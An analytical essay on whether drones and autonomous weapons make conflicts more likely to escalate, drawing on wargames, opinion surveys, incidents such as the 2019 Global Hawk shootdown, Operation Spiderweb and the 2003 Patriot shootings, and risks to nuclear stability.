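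In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but each one less likely to grow. Space Daily quotes him as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning the steps between a protest and a war. One such step is shooting down a drone, which a government can do without killing anyone.

Whether drones make war more likely overall depends on the product of the number of incidents and the chance that each one escalates. If two rivals have ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, and each incident has a 10 percent chance of escalating, they average one escalation a year. If drones raise the number of incidents to 50 and cut the chance to 1 percent, the average falls to 0.5 a year. If the chance falls only to 3 percent, the average rises to 1.5. Nobody has measured either number well, but experiments and real incidents give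 some idea of both.

### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

For his wargames, Lin-Greenberg randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing American military planners. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia had fired a missile at an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally with which Katunia had a territorial dispute. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical, and each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

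All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. One player said that "we are not going to war over a Predator," and another joked about where to bury the survivors. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

This result is unlikely to be luck. If aircraft type made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to propose strikes, all three would have been in the crewed group by chance only one time in 35. But seven teams are too few to show how rare strikes after a drone loss would be. Even if one team in three would propose strikes after losing a drone, four teams in a row would all hold back about one time in five.

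The players also cared more about losing a drone than their jokes suggest. Most of the drone teams worried that a weak response would invite further attacks, and one threatened to use force the next time. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks could wear down restraint, and sooner for a state with few drones. In another wargame he reports, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. Restraint may therefore invite more shootdowns and become harder to sustain, because each unanswered one makes the next look safer.

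Lin-Greenberg then put a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than of a crewed aircraft, even when they read that the pilot was rescued. Officers apparently treat an attack on a person as more serious than an attack on a machine, even if the person survives.

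All the players and officers were on the American side, and no civilian leaders accountable to voters took part. No opposing team played Katunia, so nobody faced the consequences of a strike. The evidence that automated systems cause escalation is even weaker. The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems*, an Australian defence paper, cites a CNA report predicting such escalation, but notes that the report is largely conceptual and lacks real cases.

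### Surveys on sending drones and shooting at them

The best numbers on how many incidents drones cause come from a survey experiment that CNAS ran in 2016. Half of the respondents read questions about drones, and half read the same questions about crewed aircraft (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, 2017). AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports that almost 70 percent were willing to send a drone into contested territory, against 38 percent for a crewed aircraft. In disputed territory, 71 percent said they would shoot down a rival's drone, and 58 percent said they would shoot down a rival's crewed aircraft.

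If these shares were the chances that a government sends an aircraft and that its rival shoots it down, the chance of a shootdown would be roughly 50 percent with drones (0.70 × 0.71) and 22 percent with crewed aircraft (0.38 × 0.58). Drones would then cause 2.3 times as many shootdowns, and would reduce the overall danger only if each shootdown were less than 44 percent as likely to escalate as the shootdown of a crewed aircraft. The wargames suggest a bigger reduction, which supports Lin-Greenberg's argument. However, survey answers may not predict government decisions, and a state that owns thousands of cheap drones may send out far more than twice as many as it would crewed aircraft.

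The survey is less useful for judging support for retaliation. CNAS asked whether respondents approved of shooting down the next military plane the rival flew into the territory. That is a mild response in kind, so the answers can't show how many people would support bombing a missile site.

Drones seem to change opinions about patrols more than opinions about air strikes. In an American survey that Political Violence at a Glance describes, 25 percent of respondents on average preferred strikes by unmanned aircraft, while 50 percent supported strikes by either type. But the public leaned towards drones for a strike on a strong rival such as China, where escalation would do the most harm.

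*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that experiments on autonomous weapons have focused almost entirely on Americans and often used "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. This suggests public opinion may hold governments back more from launching a weapon that picks its own targets than from sending a camera drone. The survey did not cover how people would want to respond if another country's weapon killed someone.

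### What governments did in real incidents

The closest real-world comparison between shooting down a drone and shooting down a crewed aircraft comes from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have been reacting to both losses, though, which weakens the comparison.

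The loss of a crew does not always lead to military retaliation either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people aboard. The United States sent a large naval force to the area, but President Nixon decided against strikes. All three wargame teams would have struck, so the wargames probably exaggerate how readily governments retaliate for the loss of a crew.

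Later incidents involving drones vary in who suffered and how the government responded.

| Incident | People harmed | Who took the blame | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran shoots down an American Global Hawk, June 2019 | None | Iran, which admitted it but said the drone was in its airspace | Air strikes planned and cancelled, then a cyberattack |
| Russian fighter hits an American Reaper over the Black Sea, March 2023 | None | Russia, which denied any contact | Protest, release of the video, more flights |
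| Militia drone hits an American base in Jordan, January 2024 | Three soldiers killed, dozens wounded | Iranian-backed militias | Air strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria |
| About 20 Russian drones enter Poland, September 2025 | None | Russia, which denied aiming at Poland | Several drones shot down, NATO consultations, extra air patrols |
| Russian missiles and at least one suspected drone reach Poland, November 2026 | No deaths reported | Russia | Emergency meetings |

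The 2019 case is the usual example of restraint. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the Global Hawk's destruction did not start a wider war because it was a drone. President Trump said much the same, telling reporters that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference". But Trump had first approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, and then called them off. He said he did so after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. No team in the wargames went as far as approving such strikes over a Predator. The Global Hawk cost $130 million, and Washington and Tehran were already in a serious crisis, so losing an expensive drone during a crisis can bring a government very close to using force.

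An Iranian commander said afterwards that his forces could also have shot down a crewed American patrol plane nearby, with about 35 people aboard, but chose not to. The only evidence for this is his statement. If it is true, Iran picked the drone because it expected a milder response, as the results of Lin-Greenberg's second wargame would predict.

Over the Black Sea, two Russian fighters dumped fuel on the Reaper before one of them struck its propeller, and its American operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia said its jets had not touched the drone. Two days after the encounter, the Pentagon published video of it from the drone's camera. The United States took no military action and kept flying, though reportedly on routes further from Crimea. If so, Russia gained something by harassing the drone, and American restraint had a drawback.

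The attack in Jordan is the only one in the table that killed anybody, and the only one that led to air strikes. This is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's theory, which concerns how a state responds to losing a drone. A government has no reason to respond mildly to the deaths of its people just because a drone killed them. However, the air strikes targeted militias, which was much less dangerous than striking Russia, so the table can't separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of a weaker opponent.

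Poland used the NATO treaty differently in its two cases. In September 2025 it invoked Article 4, which lets any member call the allies together when it feels threatened, rather than Article 5, which treats an attack on one as an attack on all. Its prime minister rejected President Trump's suggestion that the drones might have come by mistake. The large number of drones is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. Twenty independent accidents in one night would be very unlikely, but jamming can push many drones off course at once, and Belarus said that had happened. Jamming wouldn't clear Russia, though, because Russia chose to fly the drones near the border.

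The intrusion on 20 November 2026 was arguably worse because it included missiles. PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026) reports that the prime minister called it a likely provocation timed to coincide with European military exercises in Poland. Yet according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Польша не задействовала статью 4 Устава НАТО после прилета ракет и дрона* (2026), Poland blamed Russia and called an emergency meeting but did not invoke NATO's Article 4.

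Officials also changed their account of what arrived. They first reported two missiles and a suspected drone. Popa (2026), in *Consiliul NATO caută măsuri concrete după incursiunea unei rachete*, reports that a provincial governor later described one cruise missile and two jet-powered drones. Poland blamed Russia before it had settled what the objects were, which was reasonable in this case because the discrepancy did not affect who had launched them.

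The milder response may be a sign that governments are getting used to intrusions. By August, ABC News' *Russia's escalating strikes in Ukraine increasingly spilling into NATO, Romania says* (2026) called Romania the hottest part of the alliance's front line with Russia. NATO (2026) held a meeting that month on violations of Polish and Romanian airspace, and Dumitrescu (2026), in *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace*, reports that the allies again held Russia fully responsible. The response may also have been milder because NATO's council scheduled an extraordinary session for 23 November anyway, so invoking Article 4 would have added little. If governments are getting used to intrusions, each incident is less dangerous, but Russia also has less reason to keep its drones away from the border, and one may eventually kill someone.

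A response can also be mild because a stronger one was not possible. In November, Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) described the alliance's failed attempts to destroy a drone over Lithuania. An analyst who recorded only that the drone flew on would mistake the failure for restraint.

Sometimes nobody knows who sent a drone. Cole (2026) reports in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that a drone briefly crossed into Latvia on 27 November. Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which came back without identifying the intruder. Estonia sounded an alert the same morning, after warnings in Russia's neighbouring Leningrad region, whose governor reported a Ukrainian attack. The drone over Latvia could therefore have been Russian or Ukrainian, and a hasty accusation might have blamed a friendly country.

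### When software chose the target

Almost all of this evidence concerns remotely piloted drones, and most of it covers how states respond to losing one. Lin-Greenberg's reasoning probably also applies when an autonomous drone is shot down, because it too has nobody on board. But it has very little bearing on cases where an autonomous drone kills people in another country.

The few experiments on how people react to accidents involving AI suggest that they react more harshly than when only humans are involved. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, surveyed American national security experts about accidents in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought an accident deserved retaliation more when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. Scientific American's *Why We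 Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* reports a similar pattern in experiments unrelated to war, especially when an accident caused physical harm.

The public in the country that owns the weapon may react differently. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, asked Americans about mistakes that killed civilians and found that they blamed the military operator less as the machine's autonomy increased. If that holds elsewhere, the owner's government would be under little pressure at home to apologise or punish anybody, while the victim's government wanted both and its experts called for retaliation. The surveys don't establish this, because they don't ask whether people move the blame from the operator to commanders or the government.

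Respondents in these experiments also knew that the event was an accident or a mistake, which a real victim would not know. Suppose a drone crosses a border at night and destroys a guard post, killing four soldiers. The drone's owner will say that the software made an error if it did, and will probably say the same if it ordered the attack. Because the statement is the same either way, a victim who thought there was a 40 percent chance of a deliberate attack should still think so after hearing it. Fearon described this problem with announcements that a state loses nothing by making.

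Governments can also deny an attack by a piloted drone, and Russia denied the collision over the Black Sea. But the pilot of such a drone saw the target, and there is usually a recording. A drone flying without a data link may leave no witness or recording, so even its owner may not know why it attacked. Wreckage can help, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but the victim normally holds it and the owner can call it a forgery.

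An investigation also takes time. Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to Uncertainty*, argue that support for retaliation depends heavily on how certain people are about who attacked and on when they find out. They compared cyberattacks with physical ones. With a stray drone, the owner is often known but the intent is not, and it is an open question whether doubt about intent has the same effect.

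Doubt about whether an attack was deliberate can also calm a crisis. A victim that doesn't want to fight may accept a claim of software error it doesn't believe, because doing so lets both governments avoid escalating. But deliberate attackers would benefit too, and a state that has accepted one such claim will find it harder to reject the next.

No real case shows how these pressures balance. When the drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine had little room to escalate because it was already fighting a full-scale war with Russia. A clearer test would be a case in which software in one state's drone caused a death in another state while the two were at peace.

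### Questions for a new incident

These questions are in rough order of how much the answer matters. The early ones also tend to have answers sooner.

1. Did anyone die, and whose citizens were they? Deaths are the strongest single reason to expect force. If there were none, a protest or a limited reply is more likely, though 2019 shows that it isn't certain.
2. Did the state lose a drone, or did a drone attack it? The evidence for restraint applies to lost drones.
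3. Whose drone was it, and who says so? Until somebody has identified the wreckage or tracked the flight, treat any accusation as provisional.
4. Did a person choose what the drone hit? If software did, an attack outside the limits that people had set points to an error, and one inside them is the owner's responsibility even if nobody picked that particular target.
5. Could one cause, such as jamming, have sent several drones off course together? If so, their number proves little. Look at whether they carried explosives, whether they changed course after crossing the border and what lay ahead of them.
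6. How many times has this happened before? Repetition can make a government tolerant, or use up its patience. Its reply to the last two or three incidents is a better guide than its speeches.
7. What can the victim do in return? A government may hold back because it chooses to, because its weapons missed, or because the owner has nuclear weapons. Restraint of the second sort may end as soon as it buys better interceptors.
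8. What has the owner done apart from denying intent? Stopping flights near the border, paying compensation or letting outsiders examine the drone's records all cost something, so they say more than a statement does. If the flights continue unchanged, expect another incident.

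## Judging the risks of speed, error and attacks on nuclear forces

Most of the incidents in the previous section ended because a government had time to decide against retaliating. Autonomous drones could take that time away. Opposing machines might fight before anyone can step in, or one software error might send hundreds of weapons at the wrong target. Drones might also threaten the nuclear forces a government relies on to deter an attack, which could make that government afraid to wait.

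Each of these risks is a chain of events that leads to a wider war only if every step happens. If a chain has five independent steps, each with an even chance, all five happen about one time in 32, and halving the chance of any step halves the total. Real steps aren't independent. In a crisis, frightened governments move forces closer together, let machines fire sooner and assume the worst about what they see, which makes every step likelier at once. Multiplying the chances helps to find the step that is easiest to prevent, but it doesn't give a forecast of war.

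### Two swarms at close range

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons will make crises less stable because removing the human removes a delay, which gives an army an edge over a slower enemy. In their essay *Speed kills!*, they imagine two swarms facing each other in a crisis. One swarm fires after its software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, and the other fires back.

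A wider war would require several more steps.

| Link | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Both sides send autonomous weapons within range of each other | Distance between the two forces |
| Both let the weapons fire without a person's approval | A setting that requires approval |
| One side's software wrongly detects an attack | A second sensor that has to agree |
| The other side's weapons fire back | A rule to evade first |
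| The fighting reaches ships or bases with people on them | Limits on where the weapons may attack |
| A government takes it for a deliberate attack and orders more | Contact between the governments, and records of what happened |

The second link is under the most pressure. Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber warfare. He conceded that this policy might have to change if a rival was more willing to delegate such decisions. But generals also have their own reason for caution, because a fast-firing autonomous force can destroy its own side's units before anyone can stop it.

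Speed can also cause escalation without any error. In *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that a country which fears losing a conventional war quickly has a reason to turn to nuclear weapons sooner. They say autonomous systems could instead give it more time, for instance by making military communications harder to disrupt. Burgess Laird of the American research organisation RAND thinks the fear of a machine-speed attack would push governments to strike first in a crisis. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), he also warns that weapons programmed to exploit every opening might attack when an enemy pauses to signal peace.

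That last problem depends on the rules an army sets for its drones. Engineers could program drones to hold back when the other side's fire slackens, but commanders might reject that rule because an enemy who knew about it could exploit it by pausing to reload.

### RAND's "thinking machines" wargame

The best-known test of these ideas is a wargame in the RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. It is set in a future where China is the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all four have large numbers of autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong explains that the game examined whether decisions at machine speed lead to equally fast escalation.

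According to an account of the game by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, an American cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier achieved little. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched at first, then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could not see the point of the blockade, and it failed.

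China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. When China shot down their unmanned aircraft, they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, which Wong recalled "really raised the temperature". China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The game ended with China declaring victory and the American side saying it would have considered attacking China's carriers.

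RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame, but misunderstanding explains the published moves better than speed does. An AI-designed blockade baffled the American players, and the Chinese players may have thought that destroying machines carried little risk. The players seem to have had time to discuss the decisive steps, which were sinking the submarine and firing at the fleets.

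The game also limits what we can conclude from the wargames in the previous section, in which teams that lost a drone held back. In this game, the loss of unmanned aircraft led to an attack on a crewed vessel, although a blockade and the sinking of a ship had come first. A government may tolerate the loss of one drone but not of several.

RAND concluded from the game that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can pause and nobody dies when a machine is lost. Escalation is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the safe combination and China to the dangerous one, which also let China set the pace. An army that keeps people in charge may therefore have to give up the initiative.

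Players also switched weapons to higher autonomy to show resolve. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) analyses this as a tripwire, using the example of a naval blockade whose weapons will fire on any ship that comes too close. The tripwire can work if the weapons are reliable and the other side understands the warning. A captain who has not understood it may cross the line without meaning to start a fight.

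Playing one game once can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how likely it is. In 2023, CSIS ran a more controlled test, giving 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, one randomly chosen group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other group did not know them. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and over 60 percent of players in each group combined several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, in their first response.

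CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own", which goes further than the evidence. With about 15 players per group, a test can reliably detect only a very large difference, such as a quarter of one group and three quarters of the other choosing the same option. The players also made every decision themselves and had time to discuss them. The experiment is fairly good evidence that not knowing a rival's AI level doesn't make experienced officials reckless, but it can't show what happens when machines fire at each other.

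### Is a flash crash the right comparison?

Writers on AI risk often compare a war fought at machine speed to a stock-market crash, as Grey and Segerie (2025) do in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sell order hit an unsettled American market, and trading programs reacted to each other's sales. The Dow Jones index fell by about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. Prices began to recover after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in one important contract for five seconds.

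Drones have to travel, and the travel time depends mostly on how far apart the two sides are.

| Illustration | Time to arrive |
|---|---|
| Two swarms 500 metres apart, each flying at 20 metres a second | About 12 seconds |
| FPV drone flying 10 km at 100 km/h | 6 minutes |
| Jet-powered drone flying 300 km at 550 km/h | 33 minutes |
| Propeller drone flying 900 km at 180 km/h | 5 hours |

The comparison holds for the first row and for jamming, cyberattacks and automatic missile defences, which all work in seconds. It mostly fails for long-range drones, because a government that learns of a mistaken launch has time to telephone the other side. But that time helps much less if nobody can recall the drones, and a drone that flies without a radio link to defeat jamming can't receive an order to turn back.

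A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no authority can halt both sides of a battle, and nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship. However, a trading program can go on selling for hours, while a drone swarm soon runs out of ammunition or battery power, and then somebody has to order the next launch. A machine-speed clash is therefore likely to be short and violent. Whether it becomes a war depends on what people decide in the hours afterward, when they have casualties to explain and possibly no reliable record of who fired first.

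### One error in many machines

Human errors are mostly scattered. If 500 pilots each have a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong thing, about five will do so, at different times and places. Suppose instead that 500 drones run the same recognition software, and there is a 1 percent chance that it mistakes some local object, such as a type of fishing boat, for a military target. The average number of errors is still five, but there is a 99 percent chance of no errors and a 1 percent chance that all 500 drones attack fishing boats.

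Commanders would find the second case harder to foresee, because it could still happen after a hundred trouble-free missions. The victim would also find it harder to accept as an accident, because hundreds of drones striking the same kind of target on the same day look planned, whereas one stray drone looks like a malfunction. An army can guard against this by using drones with different software, or by sending a few first and checking what they hit before launching the rest.

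### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented case of a weapon making repeated identification errors is the American Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is not a drone, but its software classified objects in flight and recommended or carried out attacks on them.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing its crew of two. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that category were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The jet's identification signal had probably failed. The battery had no direct link to its headquarters, where others might have recognised the plane, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.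 They had been trained to react quickly and trust the software.

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought the radar was hostile and fired a missile that damaged it. Nobody was hurt, but a software error and a sensible human reaction had led two units on the same side into a small machine-speed exchange.

After the loss of the Tornado, the Army told Patriot crews not to let the system fire at such targets by itself. On 2 April, Patriot software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the system shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend them to fire. Because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were ready. People were involved at each step, but none of them chose to attack that aircraft.

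The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired about nine ballistic missiles within Patriot's reach. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of false alarms leads to deadly attacks on friendly aircraft. The system was designed for a heavy missile attack, in which an automatic response would have made more sense.

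None of this caused a wider conflict, mainly because the victims were allies. Britain and the United States could compare records, and neither suspected the other of an attack. The first steps in the chain, a wrong label and a fast launch, are therefore well documented, but the Patriot cases provide little evidence of how a rival would have responded.

Capability claims can also make errors more likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz describes a life cycle in which users first trust a new technology too much and later, as it improves, too little. During the early "hype period" they stop looking for errors. A government that exaggerates what its drones can do to impress an enemy may also convince its own crews, who are best placed to notice a mistake. The most dangerous time is therefore likely to be soon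 after an army receives a much-praised weapon.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields where Russia keeps long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had prepared the operation for a year and a half. It smuggled small drones into Russia and, according to Meduza's *Ukraine says it destroyed dozens of Russian warplanes* (2025), launched them from trucks parked along highways. One of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, thousands of kilometres from Ukraine.

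The Insider reports, citing President Zelensky, that Ukraine used 117 drones with as many operators. The drones were FPV quadcopters, reportedly a Ukrainian model called Osa. The Security Service of Ukraine's statement *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* describes a mix of AI and manual control, in which some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a preplanned route. The warhead then detonated automatically when the drone reached its target, which an ordinary contact fuse also does.

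This description covers navigation and possibly terminal guidance, but not software choosing among targets. Planners had chosen the airfields long before the attack. Spiderweb therefore provides little evidence about autonomous weapon systems, but it is strong evidence that cheap drones can reach bombers deep inside a country if someone takes them close enough.

The number of aircraft lost is a good test of a capability claim, because burnt bombers are visible from space.

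| Source | Count |
|---|---|
| SBU, first statement | More than 40 destroyed |
| SBU, later statement | 41 hit, most of them beyond repair |
| Drone footage, according to The Insider | Up to 23 |
| Satellite images, according to The Insider | 15 destroyed |
| Satellite images, according to Militarnyi | 13 destroyed |
| Arms Control Today | 12 destroyed |
| U.S. officials | Around 10 destroyed |

The lower counts are more reliable. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025, Arms Control Today) lists 12 aircraft, including seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one An-12 cargo plane. Militarnyi's *Operation Spider's Web* counts 13 and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counts 15. Ukraine also claimed to have hit Tu-160 bombers, but Liang found no images of any destroyed. If 12 aircraft were destroyed, about one drone in ten destroyed an aircraft, whereas Ukraine's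 figure would mean that one in three hit an aircraft.

The images also need careful interpretation. The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* explains that early pictures of the Olenya base were too blurred to be conclusive. Sharper ones from 4 June showed burn marks consistent with five destroyed aircraft, although a clean-up crew had already removed one wreck. Satellite images can also miss a plane with a hole in its wing, so the number of damaged aircraft remains uncertain. The German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider's Web* estimates that roughly 20 aircraft were destroyed or damaged.

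Russia's account was partly accurate. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, the defence ministry said it had repelled the attacks in three regions but admitted damage in Murmansk and Irkutsk, the two regions where satellite images showed wrecks.

### How Russia responded

Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. Yet Russia went ahead with peace talks in Istanbul on 2 June 2025, the day after Ukrainian drones attacked its bomber bases. After a call on 4 June, President Trump said Putin had told him he would have to respond. On the night of 5 June, Russia launched more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this a reply to Ukrainian "terrorist acts".

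It is hard to say how much of that raid was retaliation. Russia had sent 472 drones the night before Spiderweb, so a raid of that size was within its normal range, although it included many more missiles. The response was deadly but stayed conventional, as it had in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir that watches for incoming nuclear missiles.

Restraint was easier for Russia than it might be for another government. Liang cites an estimate that Russia had 52 Tu-95MS bombers in service, so it lost about 13 percent of that type. It kept its submarines and land-based missiles. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to fear that the raid was the opening of a nuclear attack. Restraint would be much harder after a similar raid on American or Chinese forces during a crisis between the two.

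In Laird's example, which is closer to that test, NATO drone swarms attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to drive a Russian force out of the Baltic states. The attack has a conventional purpose, but Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow might see it as the start of an attempt to disarm Russia. This could happen even if the software works correctly. The simplest way to prevent it is for planners to leave radars and command posts that also serve nuclear forces off the target list. But if the software chooses targets by type, it may not be able to distinguish those radars from others.

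### Could drones find mobile missiles and submarines?

Nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate by hardening some weapons and hiding others. Small drones are almost useless against hardened silos, whose steel and concrete doors can weigh 100 tonnes and are built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. The more serious claim is that large numbers of drones could find hidden weapons, such as missiles on trucks.

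Suppose a missile truck leaves its base at 40 km/h when the alarm sounds, and the attacker's drones need ten hours to fly 1,500 kilometres at 150 km/h. By the time they arrive, the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 500,000 square kilometres, up to 400 kilometres from its base. A drone that can search a strip 2 kilometres wide covers 300 square kilometres an hour, so a single sweep takes nearly 1,700 drone-hours, with the drones under air defence fire. The truck keeps to roads, which shortens the search, but tunnels, forests and decoys lengthen it. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill.

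Sensors and software have improved greatly since then, but forces trying to hide also benefit. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a report on AI that helps them by coordinating decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage.

The attacker also has to find nearly every launcher. If a country has 100 launchers and each has a 90 percent chance of being destroyed, ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about one in 38,000. Even at 99 percent each, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives, and each survivor could destroy a city.

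Submarines are even harder to track. Flying drones cannot see far below the surface. Even if an underwater drone could hear a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away, which is a generous assumption, watching a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take more than 12,000 drones. They would also struggle to report what they found, because communicating underwater is difficult (Geist and Lohn, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, RAND, 2018). The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), a wargame about Taiwan, found long-range underwater drones useful but not decisive, and weak in shallow water. Some doubt remains, because a state that learned to track submarines would keep it secret, as the United States did in the 1960s.

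Spiderweb points to a more realistic danger. Missile trucks in garages and submarines in port are in known places, as the bombers were, and drones hidden nearby would not need ten hours to arrive. A government that fears this would send its missiles into the countryside at the first sign of trouble. Its rival might take that for preparation to attack.

### How a claim alone could prompt a first strike

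Nuclear stability depends on how likely governments think their own weapons are to survive an attack. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that it can retaliate, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a RAND expert group worried AI could lead countries to believe their nuclear weapons were becoming vulnerable. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, likewise predicts that a state's perception of what AI can do will matter as much as what it actually does.

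A government that fears an attack might rate its losses at 60 if it starts a war, 65 if it is hit first, and 0 if there is peace. Striking first then looks better only if it puts the chance of being attacked above 60/65, or about 92 percent. Suppose its rival announces drones that can find and destroy missile launchers. If the government believes this, whether or not the drones work, it expects to lose its missiles in a first strike by the rival. That raises its loss from being hit first to 100, and the threshold falls to 60 percent. The government may also raise its estimate of the chance of an attack, since the rival would have more to gain from one.

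Against a nuclear power, starting the war would be nearly as bad as being hit. If being hit is a loss of 100 and starting the war is a loss of 95, striking first would still make sense only if the government thought an attack was more than 95 percent likely, so a nuclear first strike would remain very unlikely. The government might be more tempted to attack the drones in their depots with ordinary missiles, which would put the rival under pressure too. Johnson, in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, warns of "use-them-or-lose-them" situations, in which an army launches its swarm for fear of losing it.

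A frightened government could also hand more of its nuclear decisions to machines or junior officers. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Russia has since developed Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Geist and Lohn describe as a weapon for retaliating after an American first strike. Automating these decisions also creates a risk of error. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. An AI making that judgment would have to learn largely from simulated attacks, because there have been no real nuclear missile attacks.

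This chain would probably break in most cases. In most nuclear-armed states, as far as outsiders know, a launch needs a human order, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A RAND study for the U.S. Air Force found that a single technology typically enables a failure of deterrence but is rarely its main cause. An exaggerated drone claim is therefore most dangerous when a crisis has already begun and the government that hears it has few nuclear weapons or doubts that they would survive an attack.

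The claim can also mislead the government that makes it. If generals promise a president that drones can destroy 99 percent of an enemy's launchers, the president may think a disarming strike is possible. But if the enemy has 100 launchers, one would still survive on average, and the 99 percent figure would probably come from an exercise in which no one was hiding the launchers.

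## Choosing safeguards and checking that they hold

Armies can interrupt most of the paths to a wider war described above by restricting what their drones may do, and governments can agree on some of these restrictions. Each guards against a particular failure and can break down in its own way. A minister who hears that a rival's drone "has safeguards" should ask which ones, and what an outsider would notice if the rival switched them off.

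### Limits on place, time and target

A short time limit on a drone's search protects civilians even if the recognition software gets no better, because what an officer knows about an area at launch soon goes out of date. Suppose civilian cars turn onto a stretch of road at random, three an hour on average. The chance that no car arrives is 78 percent during a five-minute search and about 0.25 percent during a two-hour search.

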